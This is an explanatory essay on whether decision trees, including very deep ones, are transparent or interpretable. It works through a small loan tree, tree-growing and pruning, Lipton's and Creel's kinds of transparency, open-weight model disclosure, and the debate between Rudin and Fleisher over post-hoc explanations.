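# Interpretability, Transparency and Very Deep Decision Trees

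## Decision trees and why people call them understandable

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that sorts a case by a sequence of tests. Each test selects the branch the case follows next, until the case reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Researchers have grown such trees from data since the 1960s, and for much of that time the tree has served as the standard example of a model that people can understand. Most textbook trees are small, but the method does not limit their size, and a tree can grow to a million leaves. People disagree about whether a tree that large is still understandable, partly because authors define "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" differently.

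### Models, features and predictions

A model, in machine learning, is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. The description consists of features, which are recorded properties of the case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure. The answer is the model's prediction. (The word covers any output, including the diagnosis of an illness that the patient already has.)

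Developers obtain the function through training instead of writing it themselves. In supervised learning, which *ML interpretability* (Räz 2024) takes as the standard setting, they collect cases whose right answers they already know, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those answers. They then test the model on cases not used in training, since a model that only reproduces its training cases is of little use. The trained model is a fixed function that one can study without knowing how it arose. Räz distinguishes understanding this function from understanding the training process, and the dispute about very deep trees is almost entirely about the function.

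### A loan tree

An imaginary bank decides on loans with the following tree. The numbers in brackets show where 100 applicants end up.

```
Test 1: past default?
  yes -> refuse (10)
  no  -> Test 2: income under 20,000?
           no  -> grant (60)
           yes -> Test 3: guarantor?
                    yes -> grant (12)
                    no  -> refuse (18)
```

Ten applicants have defaulted on an earlier loan, so the bank refuses them at test 1. Sixty have no past default and an income of 20,000 or more, so they get loans at test 2. The other 30 go on to test 3, where the 12 with a guarantor get loans and the 18 without one do not. In all, the bank grants 72 loans and refuses 28.

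The tree's three tests and four leaves are its nodes, so its size is seven, though many authors count only the leaves and would say four. The first test is the root. A path is the sequence of tests and answers from the root to a leaf, so a tree has exactly as many paths as leaves. For example, an applicant with no past default, an income under 20,000 and no guarantor follows a path that ends in refusal. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which is three here, although an applicant with a past default faces only one test.

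### How a tree grows

A bank could write this tree by hand, but it would usually learn it from records. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the first algorithm for doing so to Morgan and Sonquist in 1963. The best-known successors are CART ("classification and regression trees") and a family of programs by Ross Quinlan that began with ID3. They all work from the top down, starting with the whole set of training cases. The algorithm tries the available tests and keeps the one that best separates cases with different answers. That test divides the set into parts, and the algorithm repeats the search on each part.

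"Best separates" needs a measure. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, took one from information theory. If a set contains p cases of one class and n of the other, its information content in bits is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

Entropy is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 1 when the classes are equal in number. Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for an unspecified activity and 5 not, which gives 0.940 bits. Four features describe each morning: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. If the mornings are divided by outlook, the four overcast mornings are all suitable, so they contribute 0 bits. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable and three of the five rainy ones, and each of these groups has 0.971 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.694, so the test on outlook gains 0.246 bits. Humidity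 would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. ID3 therefore puts outlook at the root. It then finds that humidity separates the suitable sunny mornings from the unsuitable ones, and that wind does the same for the rainy mornings. The finished tree has three tests and five leaves, and does not use temperature.

CART instead uses the Gini index for this purpose, which for class shares p₁, p₂ and so on is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ). The choice of measure matters less here than the fact that the algorithm fixes one test at a time and, as Rudin and colleagues point out, never goes back to repair a bad one. This kind of procedure, called greedy, is fast but can miss a smaller tree that works equally well. Finding the best tree of a given size is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, though some newer algorithms do search for the smallest good tree on datasets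 of moderate size.

### Why trees need pruning

If nothing stops it, the algorithm keeps dividing the data until every leaf contains cases of a single class. Räz notes that a tree without a size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly. The exception is a dataset in which two identical cases have different classes. Such a tree overfits, meaning that it also fits chance patterns and recording errors in the data and does worse on new cases.

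One remedy is to stop early. Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a page of teaching material for developers, suggests a maximum depth, such as 10, or a minimum number of training cases per leaf. The other remedy is pruning: let the tree grow, then turn some of its tests back into leaves, typically after checking on a separate set of cases which branches are worth keeping. CART's version puts a price on leaves. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide to a Python programming library, the cost of a tree T is

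R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|,

where R(T) is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, |T| is the number of leaves, and α is a number of the developer's choosing. Pruning looks for the cut-back version of the tree with the lowest cost.

The loan tree is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the 100 applicants are the training set and loan officers had decided their cases exactly as the tree does. The full tree then makes no errors, so the sum of its error rate and α for each leaf is 4α. If test 2 becomes a leaf that grants a loan to everybody without a past default, test 3 disappears with it. The tree now gets 18 applicants wrong, and the sum is 0.18 + 2α. Granting every application without any test gets 28 wrong, and the sum is 0.28 + α. The full tree therefore has the lowest sum when α is below 0.09, the two-leaf tree when α is between 0.09 and 0.10, and the single leaf when α is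 above 0.10. Removing test 3 alone never gives the lowest sum, because it removes only one leaf and adds 12 errors.

The purpose of pruning is to improve accuracy on new cases, and a more readable tree is a by-product. Quinlan did connect the two. He preferred the simpler of two trees that both fit the training set because it was more likely to have captured real structure in the problem, and he thought a needlessly complex tree was a suspect explanation of the data. But this argument favours small trees only where the extra tests contribute nothing. With enough data and a complicated enough subject, the lower tests of a deep tree do improve its predictions, and pruning for accuracy will keep them.

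### How large a deep tree can be

Molnar's *Decision trees* states that a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. The maximum is two leaves at depth 1, four at depth 2 and eight at depth 3. A tree reaches this maximum when it is full, meaning that every path has length d. The loan tree has depth 3 but only four leaves, because one answer to each of its first two tests leads straight to a leaf. It is a one-sided tree, or decision list, which is a series of rules tried in order until one applies. A one-sided tree of depth d has d + 1 leaves.

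| Depth | Leaves, full tree | Nodes, full tree | Leaves, one-sided tree | Nodes, one-sided tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 11 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 21 | 41 |

At depth 20, the full tree has about 50,000 times as many leaves as the one-sided tree, but a single case passes through at most 20 tests in either. Trees grown from real data lie somewhere between these extremes, so "a very deep tree" can mean a list that fits on one page or a tree too large to print. The amount of training data also limits how full a deep tree can be. scikit-learn's documentation warns that the number of training cases needed to fill a tree doubles with each further level, and suggests five cases per leaf as a starting value. At that rate, a full tree of depth 20 needs more than five million cases.

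### The case for calling trees understandable

People call decision trees understandable in large part because their tests are simple. In an ordinary tree, each test compares one feature with a fixed value or category, as in "income under 20,000". *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses only such tests for this reason, and treats "oblique" trees, whose tests combine several features in one formula, as harder to follow.

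A tree is also easy to draw, while most models are not. The graph of a function needs an axis for every feature, so it is hard to draw on paper with more than two or three. A tree can be drawn without this limit. Räz adds that a small tree remains understandable even when the data contain a great many features, since one can ignore every feature that the tree does not test. Molnar's example is a tree of depth 2 that predicts how many bicycles a rental firm will hire out in a day. The entire model consists of four forecasts: about 1,800 up to the 105th day of the records, about 3,900 from then to the 430th, and after that 4,600 if the temperature is below 12 degrees and 6,600 if it is above.

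One can also trace every decision from root to leaf through clear thresholds or categories, which is why *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) rates basic trees as highly interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can grasp how they work. Each route is a series of conditions joined by "and", such as "no past default and income under 20,000 and no guarantor, therefore refuse". Following it takes no mathematics, as Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A nurse could use a tree as a list of questions for a patient, and Rudin and colleagues give a hospital's choice of treatments as a case where this is convenient. Some authors also claim that trees resemble the way people decide. Räz quotes a well-known statistics textbook which suggests that this resemblance is "perhaps" why trees are popular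 among medical scientists, but the claim is much more speculative than the other reasons.

Decision trees are usually contrasted with neural networks. A neural network passes the feature values through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and the largest networks are now far bigger. A reader can nearly always understand a single test in a tree, but seldom a single weight. scikit-learn accordingly calls the tree a "white box" and the neural network a "black box".

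Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+," but gave them only a B for prediction. He supported the A+ with a story from the late 1970s, when he was studying delays in criminal trials and explained a large decision tree to a meeting of Colorado judges. One of its tests singled out District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were slow. The story is good evidence that an outsider can pick a meaningful test out of a large tree, but much weaker evidence that any of the judges understood the whole tree, whose size Breiman does not report.

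Molnar finds decision trees very interpretable "as long as they are short". Räz calls only small trees interpretable and says that interpretability declines gradually as a tree grows. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls trees inherently interpretable, but limits its own example to depth 3 to keep the drawing compact.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which simple tests make a decision tree hard to understand. Suppose the right answer depends only on whether one quantity exceeds another, such as whether an applicant's income is greater than their debts. A person can state this rule in a few words, but a tree whose tests compare one feature with one fixed number can only approximate it. The tree has to build the boundary as a staircase, testing whether income and debts are each under 10,000,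 then under 20,000, and so on, and a closer approximation needs more steps. Although each test is simple and anyone can trace every route through the tree, the resulting mass of if-then rules is, according to the paper, only as informative to a human reader as the weights of a neural network.

So some of the reasons for calling trees understandable may hold even if others fail. The remaining questions are which reasons still hold when a tree grows from four leaves to a million, and whether those are enough to justify calling it understandable.

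## What it means for a model to be transparent

Scikit-learn calls a decision tree a "white box", which means that it is transparent. People use "transparent" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that an organisation discloses that it uses a model, discloses what information goes into it, or publishes the model itself. At other times they mean that someone who has the model can follow how it gets from a case to an answer.

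### Disclosure and intelligible workings

If the bank kept its loan tree secret, its staff could follow every decision, but applicants would know nothing about how the bank had reached it. The bank could instead replace the tree with a large neural network and publish every weight on its website. Everybody would then have access to the model, but nobody could explain in plain words why it had refused a particular applicant.

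In policy debates, transparency often means disclosure. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models, including the training data, the risks and the effects on society. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives an average of 40 for the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could in principle score 100 with a model whose calculations nobody can follow, while the bank would score close to 0 if it disclosed nothing about a tree with four leaves.

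In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) object that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. It helps to use "disclosure" for making a system visible and "transparent" for a model whose workings can be inspected step by step. This definition of "transparent" doesn't specify what the inspector has to learn from the inspection.

### Lipton's three levels

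In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers transparency at the level of the entire model, its components and its training algorithm.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. In the strictest sense, Lipton writes, a model is transparent if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". He then offers what looks like a practical test, which is that a person given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) should be able to "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The loan tree passes easily, since it fits in a few lines and no applicant faces more than three tests. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is a lot for trees, since a tree with ten leaves and one with ten thousand are only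 three orders of magnitude apart.

The practical test is also weaker than the strict definition. An applicant with a past default is refused at test 1, so anyone who checks that decision can step through every calculation behind it without learning how the tree treats incomes or guarantors. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) argues that if one traceable path were enough, a model could count as transparent because some input immediately produces an error message. She finds it ambiguous whether Lipton's wording requires one path or all of them. The loan tree has only four paths, so tracing them all takes a reader perhaps a minute longer than tracing one. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work behind a single prediction, and he gives the decision tree as an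 example of a model where they differ.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation in the model "admits an intuitive explanation". In the loan tree, the inputs are a past default, an income and a guarantor. The only parameter is a sum of money, 20,000, and the only calculation is checking whether the income is below it.

A small tree can be simulatable without being decomposable. Suppose the bank buys its data from a scoring firm, which supplies three features called F1, F2 and F3. Each is a weighted mixture of forty account records, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tree keeps its shape, but test 1 now checks whether F1 is above 0.62, and the other two tests are similar. A person can still view the whole tree at once and work out any answer in seconds, but no one outside the scoring firm can say what a refusal is based on. Lipton likewise says that decomposability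 rules out some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features", however simple they are otherwise. Conversely, a tree made of thousands of plainly worded tests can be decomposable but far too large for anyone to contemplate at once.

The parts of a model can mislead even when each has a plain meaning. Lipton's example is a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted features. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or infancy. Tests in a tree can mislead in a similar way. "Guarantor?" has a plain meaning, but having a guarantor makes no difference to 70 of the 100 applicants, because the tree decides their cases before it reaches test 3. Someone who saw the three tests as a bare list would probably assume that a guarantor always helps.

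Lipton's last level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. (In policy writing, the phrase usually means disclosing the factors behind an automated decision.) His example is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its training will provably converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data.

Tree-growing algorithms allow a more modest kind of understanding. Suppose the bank grew the loan tree from its 100 applicants, and that after test 1 the algorithm had to choose between the income test and the guarantor test. Ninety applicants remain, of whom the loan officers had refused 18. The income test separates out 60 people who all got loans, leaving the 18 refusals in a mixed group of 30. The guarantor test would also separate out people who all got loans, leaving the 18 refusals in a mixed group of everyone without a guarantor.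 Under both entropy and the Gini index, the better test is the one that leaves the smaller mixed group. The algorithm therefore chooses the income test first unless more than 48 of the 60 better-off applicants have a guarantor. Anyone with the records can check this choice, but because the algorithm is greedy, the finished tree is not guaranteed to be the smallest that would work.

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks have algorithmic transparency. Lipton says they don't, because nobody can guarantee in advance that their training will work on a new problem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent and notes that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) takes a position in between, because the usual algorithm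 is easy to write down but developers choose its settings, such as the learning rate, largely by rules of thumb. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the standard. Lipton requires a proof of where the steps lead, while *Apriori Knowledge* requires only that one can state them. By either standard, algorithmic transparency helps little with very deep trees, because the same algorithm can grow a tree with four leaves or a million.

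Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. The loan officers whose decisions the tree imitates also lack them, although they can offer reasons afterwards.

### Creel's three kinds

Creel comes to the subject from scientific computing. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Some physicists want to be able to check how it chooses. She studies opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, so she leaves out questions of concealment and disclosure, and of whether readers have the training to understand what they are given.

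In her scheme, functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. The loan tree's rule is to lend to people with no past default who have either an income of at least 20,000 or a guarantor. A person can know this rule without having seen any of the program's code.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. One programmer might write the loan tree as three nested conditions, while another might store the nodes in a table and write a loop that walks through it. If one of them types "20,000 or under" instead of "under 20,000", an applicant with exactly 20,000 goes on to test 3, and a person who knows only the rule cannot detect the error. Creel describes a real case from cosmology, in which scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard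 software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that had gone unnoticed in their field.

Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. A bank is more likely to have trouble with its inputs. If a clerk enters a monthly income where the program expects a yearly one, the program treats an applicant who earns 30,000 a year as earning 2,500. It then applies test 3 and refuses the applicant if they have no guarantor. The tree and the code are both correct, so studying them will not reveal the mistake.

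Creel holds that each kind can exist without the others. *Contextual Trust* (2023) suggests that in some settings source code also gives a good enough description of the algorithm. The loan tree is surely one such case, since anybody who understands its three nested conditions also understands the lending rule. In large programs, people can have the source code without being able to describe the algorithm. Creel describes climate models to which programmers have added local fixes over the years that have no theoretical basis but are needed to make the model work. Although people wrote all of that code, it can be impossible to say what algorithm the whole model now follows.

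Creel relates her kinds to Lipton's levels herself, largely in footnotes, and the result is roughly this:

| Kind of transparency | In the loan tree | Nearest of the three levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | The lending rule | Simulatability, as contemplating the whole model; algorithmic transparency, for the training procedure |
| Structural | How the program stores and applies the three tests | Simulatability, as stepping through the calculation; decomposability |
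| Run | What the program received and did in one applicant's case | None |

Lipton's categories fit Creel's poorly. Simulatability appears in two rows because Creel treats contemplating a model and stepping through it as different achievements. A machine-learning system also contains two algorithms, one that does the training and one that training produces. Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the training algorithm, whereas functional transparency covers both, so calling a neural network functionally opaque is ambiguous unless one specifies which algorithm is meant. Lipton also has no counterpart to run transparency. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) matches Creel's kinds one to one with another three-part scheme, which it also finds echoed in Lipton, but Creel's own footnotes do not support such a neat correspondence.

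The tree with anonymous features also shows that Creel's scheme has no proper place for what a feature means. Someone can state the F1 tree's rule exactly and know precisely how the code applies it, and so have both functional and structural transparency, without knowing what F1 stands for. This counts against Creel's belief that structural transparency captures the best of both simulatability and decomposability. Run transparency comes closest to covering the gap, since it includes knowing how the data were collected, but F1 means the same thing on every run. What F1 means may matter more to a refused applicant than anything else in the table.

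### Who has to follow the workings

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people may use "opacity" to mean either a property of a system or the situation of a person trying to know something about it. In the second sense, describing a model as opaque or transparent is incomplete without specifying to whom.

The analyst who designed F1 knows the forty records and their weights, so the F1 tree is decomposable for the analyst, though slightly tedious to work through. An auditor could reach the same position with the firm's documentation and some time. An applicant who reads in a letter that "F1 was 0.71" has learned nothing usable. In the monthly income example, the applicant has the advantage. The developer sees a correct tree and correct code, and the auditor may not sample that case, but an applicant whose letter gives an income of 2,500 will spot the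 error at once.

Creel argues that doctors who use diagnostic software would find a step-by-step record of its calculations useless, though the people who build and maintain the software could use the record to find some kinds of fault. A short list of the symptoms that counted most would be more useful to the doctors, but a separate method has to produce that list after the diagnosis.

The audience for a model's transparency can be inside the organisation that uses it. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), which draws on interviews with people who build and use machine learning in the public sector, found that some teams that could build neural networks often chose simpler models, partly because their colleagues would otherwise not accept the results. Some practitioners also valued a degree of opacity because it stopped people from gaming the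 system. Lipton gives an example of such gaming with credit scores, where a borrower can improve a debt ratio by periodically asking for higher credit limits while spending no more, without becoming any better able to repay.

If the bank published its tree, applicants would learn exactly what income to claim. They would also learn that adding a guarantor can turn a rejection into an approval, but the bank would have less reason to keep that secret because a guarantor really does make a loan safer. The case for disclosure can therefore differ between tests in the same small tree.

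### An open-weight language model

Open-weight language models are a good test of how far disclosure can go. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and it is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the strongest open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

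Anyone with enough storage (5.6 terabytes, at two bytes per number) can therefore look up every number in the model. The workings can also be inspected step by step in a minimal sense, since, as Creel remarks of computer programs in general, one can always trace the path of execution. But each of those 104 billion parameters is used in roughly one multiplication for every piece of text. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 3,300 years to check the first piece of an answer, which makes the model about as far from simulatable as anything people use.

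More time would not solve the problem. Creel considers a much smaller network that classifies images, and grants that a patient observer could predict its answer by tracing the response of each of its thousands of neurons. The observer still would not know why the network had succeeded or how much each neuron had contributed. The same is true of K3.1 Pro, which is vastly larger. It fails decomposability because almost none of its weights has a plain meaning on its own, and it lacks functional transparency because nobody can state the rules it has learned. By contrast, anyone who traces a path through a tree of any size with ordinary features can say what was tested at each step and what the result was.

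Publishing the weights helps with run transparency. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which simulates survey respondents with language models, includes an open-weight model for comparison partly because researchers can fix its version and rerun it indefinitely, while a company may change a hosted model without researchers noticing. An auditor can likewise repeat a suspicious answer on the same weights, then change one word of the question and see what changes. The auditor will still not know what happened inside a bank's own installation on a given day unless the bank kept records.

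Releasing a model's weights is also only partial disclosure. Stanford HAI calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it reveals a significant amount about its practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows the five open-weight developers ahead of the eight closed ones in every area, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish weights and remain quite opaque about much else. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model's further training in general terms, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) across "hundreds of downstream domains". In August 2026, before K3.1 Pro appeared, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

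Mozilla's report also mentions a fuller disclosure, by a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Outsiders can use such materials to study how a model was made and perhaps find out why it does badly on some subject. But they still face the same calculation, with the same uninterpreted weights, when they want to know why it gave a particular answer.

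## What "interpretable" and "explainable" add, and how usage conflicts

A person could trace every calculation in Kimi K3.1 Pro and still not understand the model. Authors usually describe this missing understanding with the words "interpretable" and "explainable". Both words imply that someone must understand something, but authors disagree about what that person must understand, whether a separate explanation of the model is enough, and which word refers to which idea.

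### Definitions in computer science

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and calls a machine-learning system interpretable if it is able "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". A system could therefore qualify because its model is simple enough to read, like the loan tree, or because it comes with a separate explanation of a model that nobody can read. Most of the difficulty now lies in defining "explain", and Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that they have no formal definition of explanation.

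They are more specific about when people need interpretability, arguing that the need arises when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be measured, as with the estimated position of a missile. A bank's goals are incomplete, for instance, if it wants to lend fairly but cannot list every kind of unfairness beforehand. An accuracy score will not reveal an unlisted kind, but someone who reads the tests in the loan tree may recognise it. Advertising servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision-avoidance systems do without interpretability, either because errors have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so well that people trust the results.

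Doshi-Velez and Kim also separate global from local interpretability. Global interpretability means knowing the general patterns in a model, which helps when looking for bias. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for one decision, such as rejecting a loan application.

Lipton uses "interpretability" to cover both transparency, with its three levels, and post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model's output after training. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture, or a comparison with similar cases ("the model calls this tumour malignant because it looks a lot like these other tumours"). It need not describe how the model works. This approach appeals to developers because they can keep their most accurate model and interpret it afterwards. Lipton remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since people may reach a decision by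 one process and explain it by another. The bank's loan officers would therefore count as interpretable although they fail every test of transparency. Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability means little unless its author defines the term.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts interpretability with explanation. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, whose form developers restrict so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. A bank might require, for example, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, a condition that the loan tree meets. Rudin thinks that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field. With tables of meaningful features, a model that uses few of them is often easier to understand, but it would be pointless to require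 a model that classifies photographs to use few pixels. An explanation, in the usage Rudin criticises, is a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of the first.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. They call explainability active, covering anything a model does to clarify its internal functions, and define it relative to an audience. On this view the loan tree is interpretable as it stands, and becomes explainable when the bank's software prints "refused: income under 20,000 and no guarantor". But their glossary, on the same page, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning, which sounds just as active.

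Researchers are still proposing new definitions. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as how far an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of something, such as a model, an event or an account. It defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. Under this definition of interpretability, a refusal letter can be more or less interpretable, just as a model can, and two people may take different meanings from the same letter.

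### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin criticizes the practice of using an opaque model for a serious decision, such as bail or medical treatment, and adding a second model to explain the first. She argues that the second model cannot be completely faithful to the first, because if it were, it would do the same job and nobody would need the opaque model. If the second model agrees with the first in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten describes an answer that the first did not give. If people cannot tell which explanations are wrong, they have reason to distrust them all.

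An explanation model may give the right answers but reach them in the wrong way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's behaviour that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use no racial information beyond what comes through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

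The same thing can happen with the loan tree. Suppose 27 of the 28 refused applicants are tenants, but only 2 of the 72 approved applicants are. The rule "refuse tenants" then agrees with the tree on 97 of the 100 applicants. A letter saying "we refused you because you rent your home" would still be false, because the tree never tests housing status.

Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image matter, but not how the network uses them.

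Rudin also objects to the practical problems of using a black-box model such as COMPAS. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it at once if they could read the model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one error. An explanation model does not prevent such errors, and anyone looking for faults then has to check two models instead of one.

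She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She bases both proposals on her belief that serious decisions rarely require a black box.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is sound for a second model that covers every case, but it does not rule out an exact explanation of a single case. Such an explanation can be entirely correct and still be unable to replace the model, because it covers only that case. The path an applicant follows through a decision tree is an example.

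### A defence from the philosophy of science

Fleisher (2022) gives the best reply to Rudin in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He grants that an explanation model computes something different from the original and sometimes gives different answers, but argues that it can still provide much understanding, because scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases.

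Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method from 2016 for explaining single decisions. LIME makes many altered copies of a case and runs the opaque model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving the most importance to copies that resemble the original. In one well-known test, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Fleisher argues that LIME's weighted sum departs from the truth in the way a good scientific model does. It is simple enough to follow, identifies features that make no difference, and highlights the causes that matter in the case at hand.

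This reply deals well with the false letter to tenants. LIME would change "tenant" to "owner" and, because the loan tree's output would stay the same, give housing little or no weight. The misleading rule came from observing which applicants were refused, whereas LIME experiments on the model. Rudin's example about race is therefore stronger against explanations based on observed correlations than against those based on experiments.

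A method that experiments can still mislead, however. The loan tree has eight possible combinations of past default, income above or below 20,000, and guarantor. If one gives all eight equal importance (which LIME would not) and fits the best weighted sum, the result is

score = 0.5 − 0.75 × (past default) + 0.25 × (income of 20,000 or more) + 0.25 × (guarantor),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Granting a loan whenever the score exceeds 0.6 reproduces the tree's answer in all eight cases. But an applicant with a past default who saw these weights would gather that a guarantor counts in their favour. They might go and find one, only for the tree to refuse them again at test 1 without ever asking about guarantors.

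Fleisher's comparison with physics also leaves out that physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, while someone who receives a single explanation of a loan decision usually has no idea how far to trust it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) addresses this by defending approximate explanations only where researchers have carefully defined their limits and tested their reliability. This requirement is demanding, because the paper itself cites work showing that many popular methods give unstable explanations, and a proof that SHAP, one of the most widely used, can do no better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a neural network behaves.

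Fleisher and Rudin disagree more about what counts as understanding than about what a bank should do. Fleisher accepts that there is strong reason to prefer an interpretable model when it is about as accurate as an opaque one, and sees post-hoc methods as useful when it is less accurate. On either view, a bank that could use the loan tree without losing accuracy would have no reason to use a neural network and explain it afterwards.

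### Whether anyone needs the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the focus of the debate. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property amounts to interpretability. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, says one source of confusion is that people may want to know either what caused an output or what justified it, and the two can differ. For example, the firing of a colleague's neurons may cause their answer, but someone who asks for the reasons behind it wants the justification.

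Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as avoiding discrimination. People who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem overlook other ways to achieve that end. For example, an auditor who suspects that a bank treats men and women differently can compare refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants without understanding the bank's model. Grote takes a related view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from working well on new patients or stop doctors from making good decisions with its help.

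Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Understanding may be valuable in itself, and even if it is only a means, it may serve many ends, as money does. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness is another reason for caution. The auditor's comparison works because the auditor already suspects sex discrimination. If the bank's model disadvantages people in a way nobody has thought of, the auditor has no test to run, and reading the model may be the only way to find out. Krishnan's advice is best where people can state what they want precisely enough to measure it. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

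Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, keep the concept of interpretability but separate it from explanation. They point out that philosophers have long had theories of what an explanation is, and that neural networks meet the conditions of the four best known. In one of these theories, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and particular facts. The other three require a statistical law, a chain of causes, or a mechanism made up of parts and their activities.

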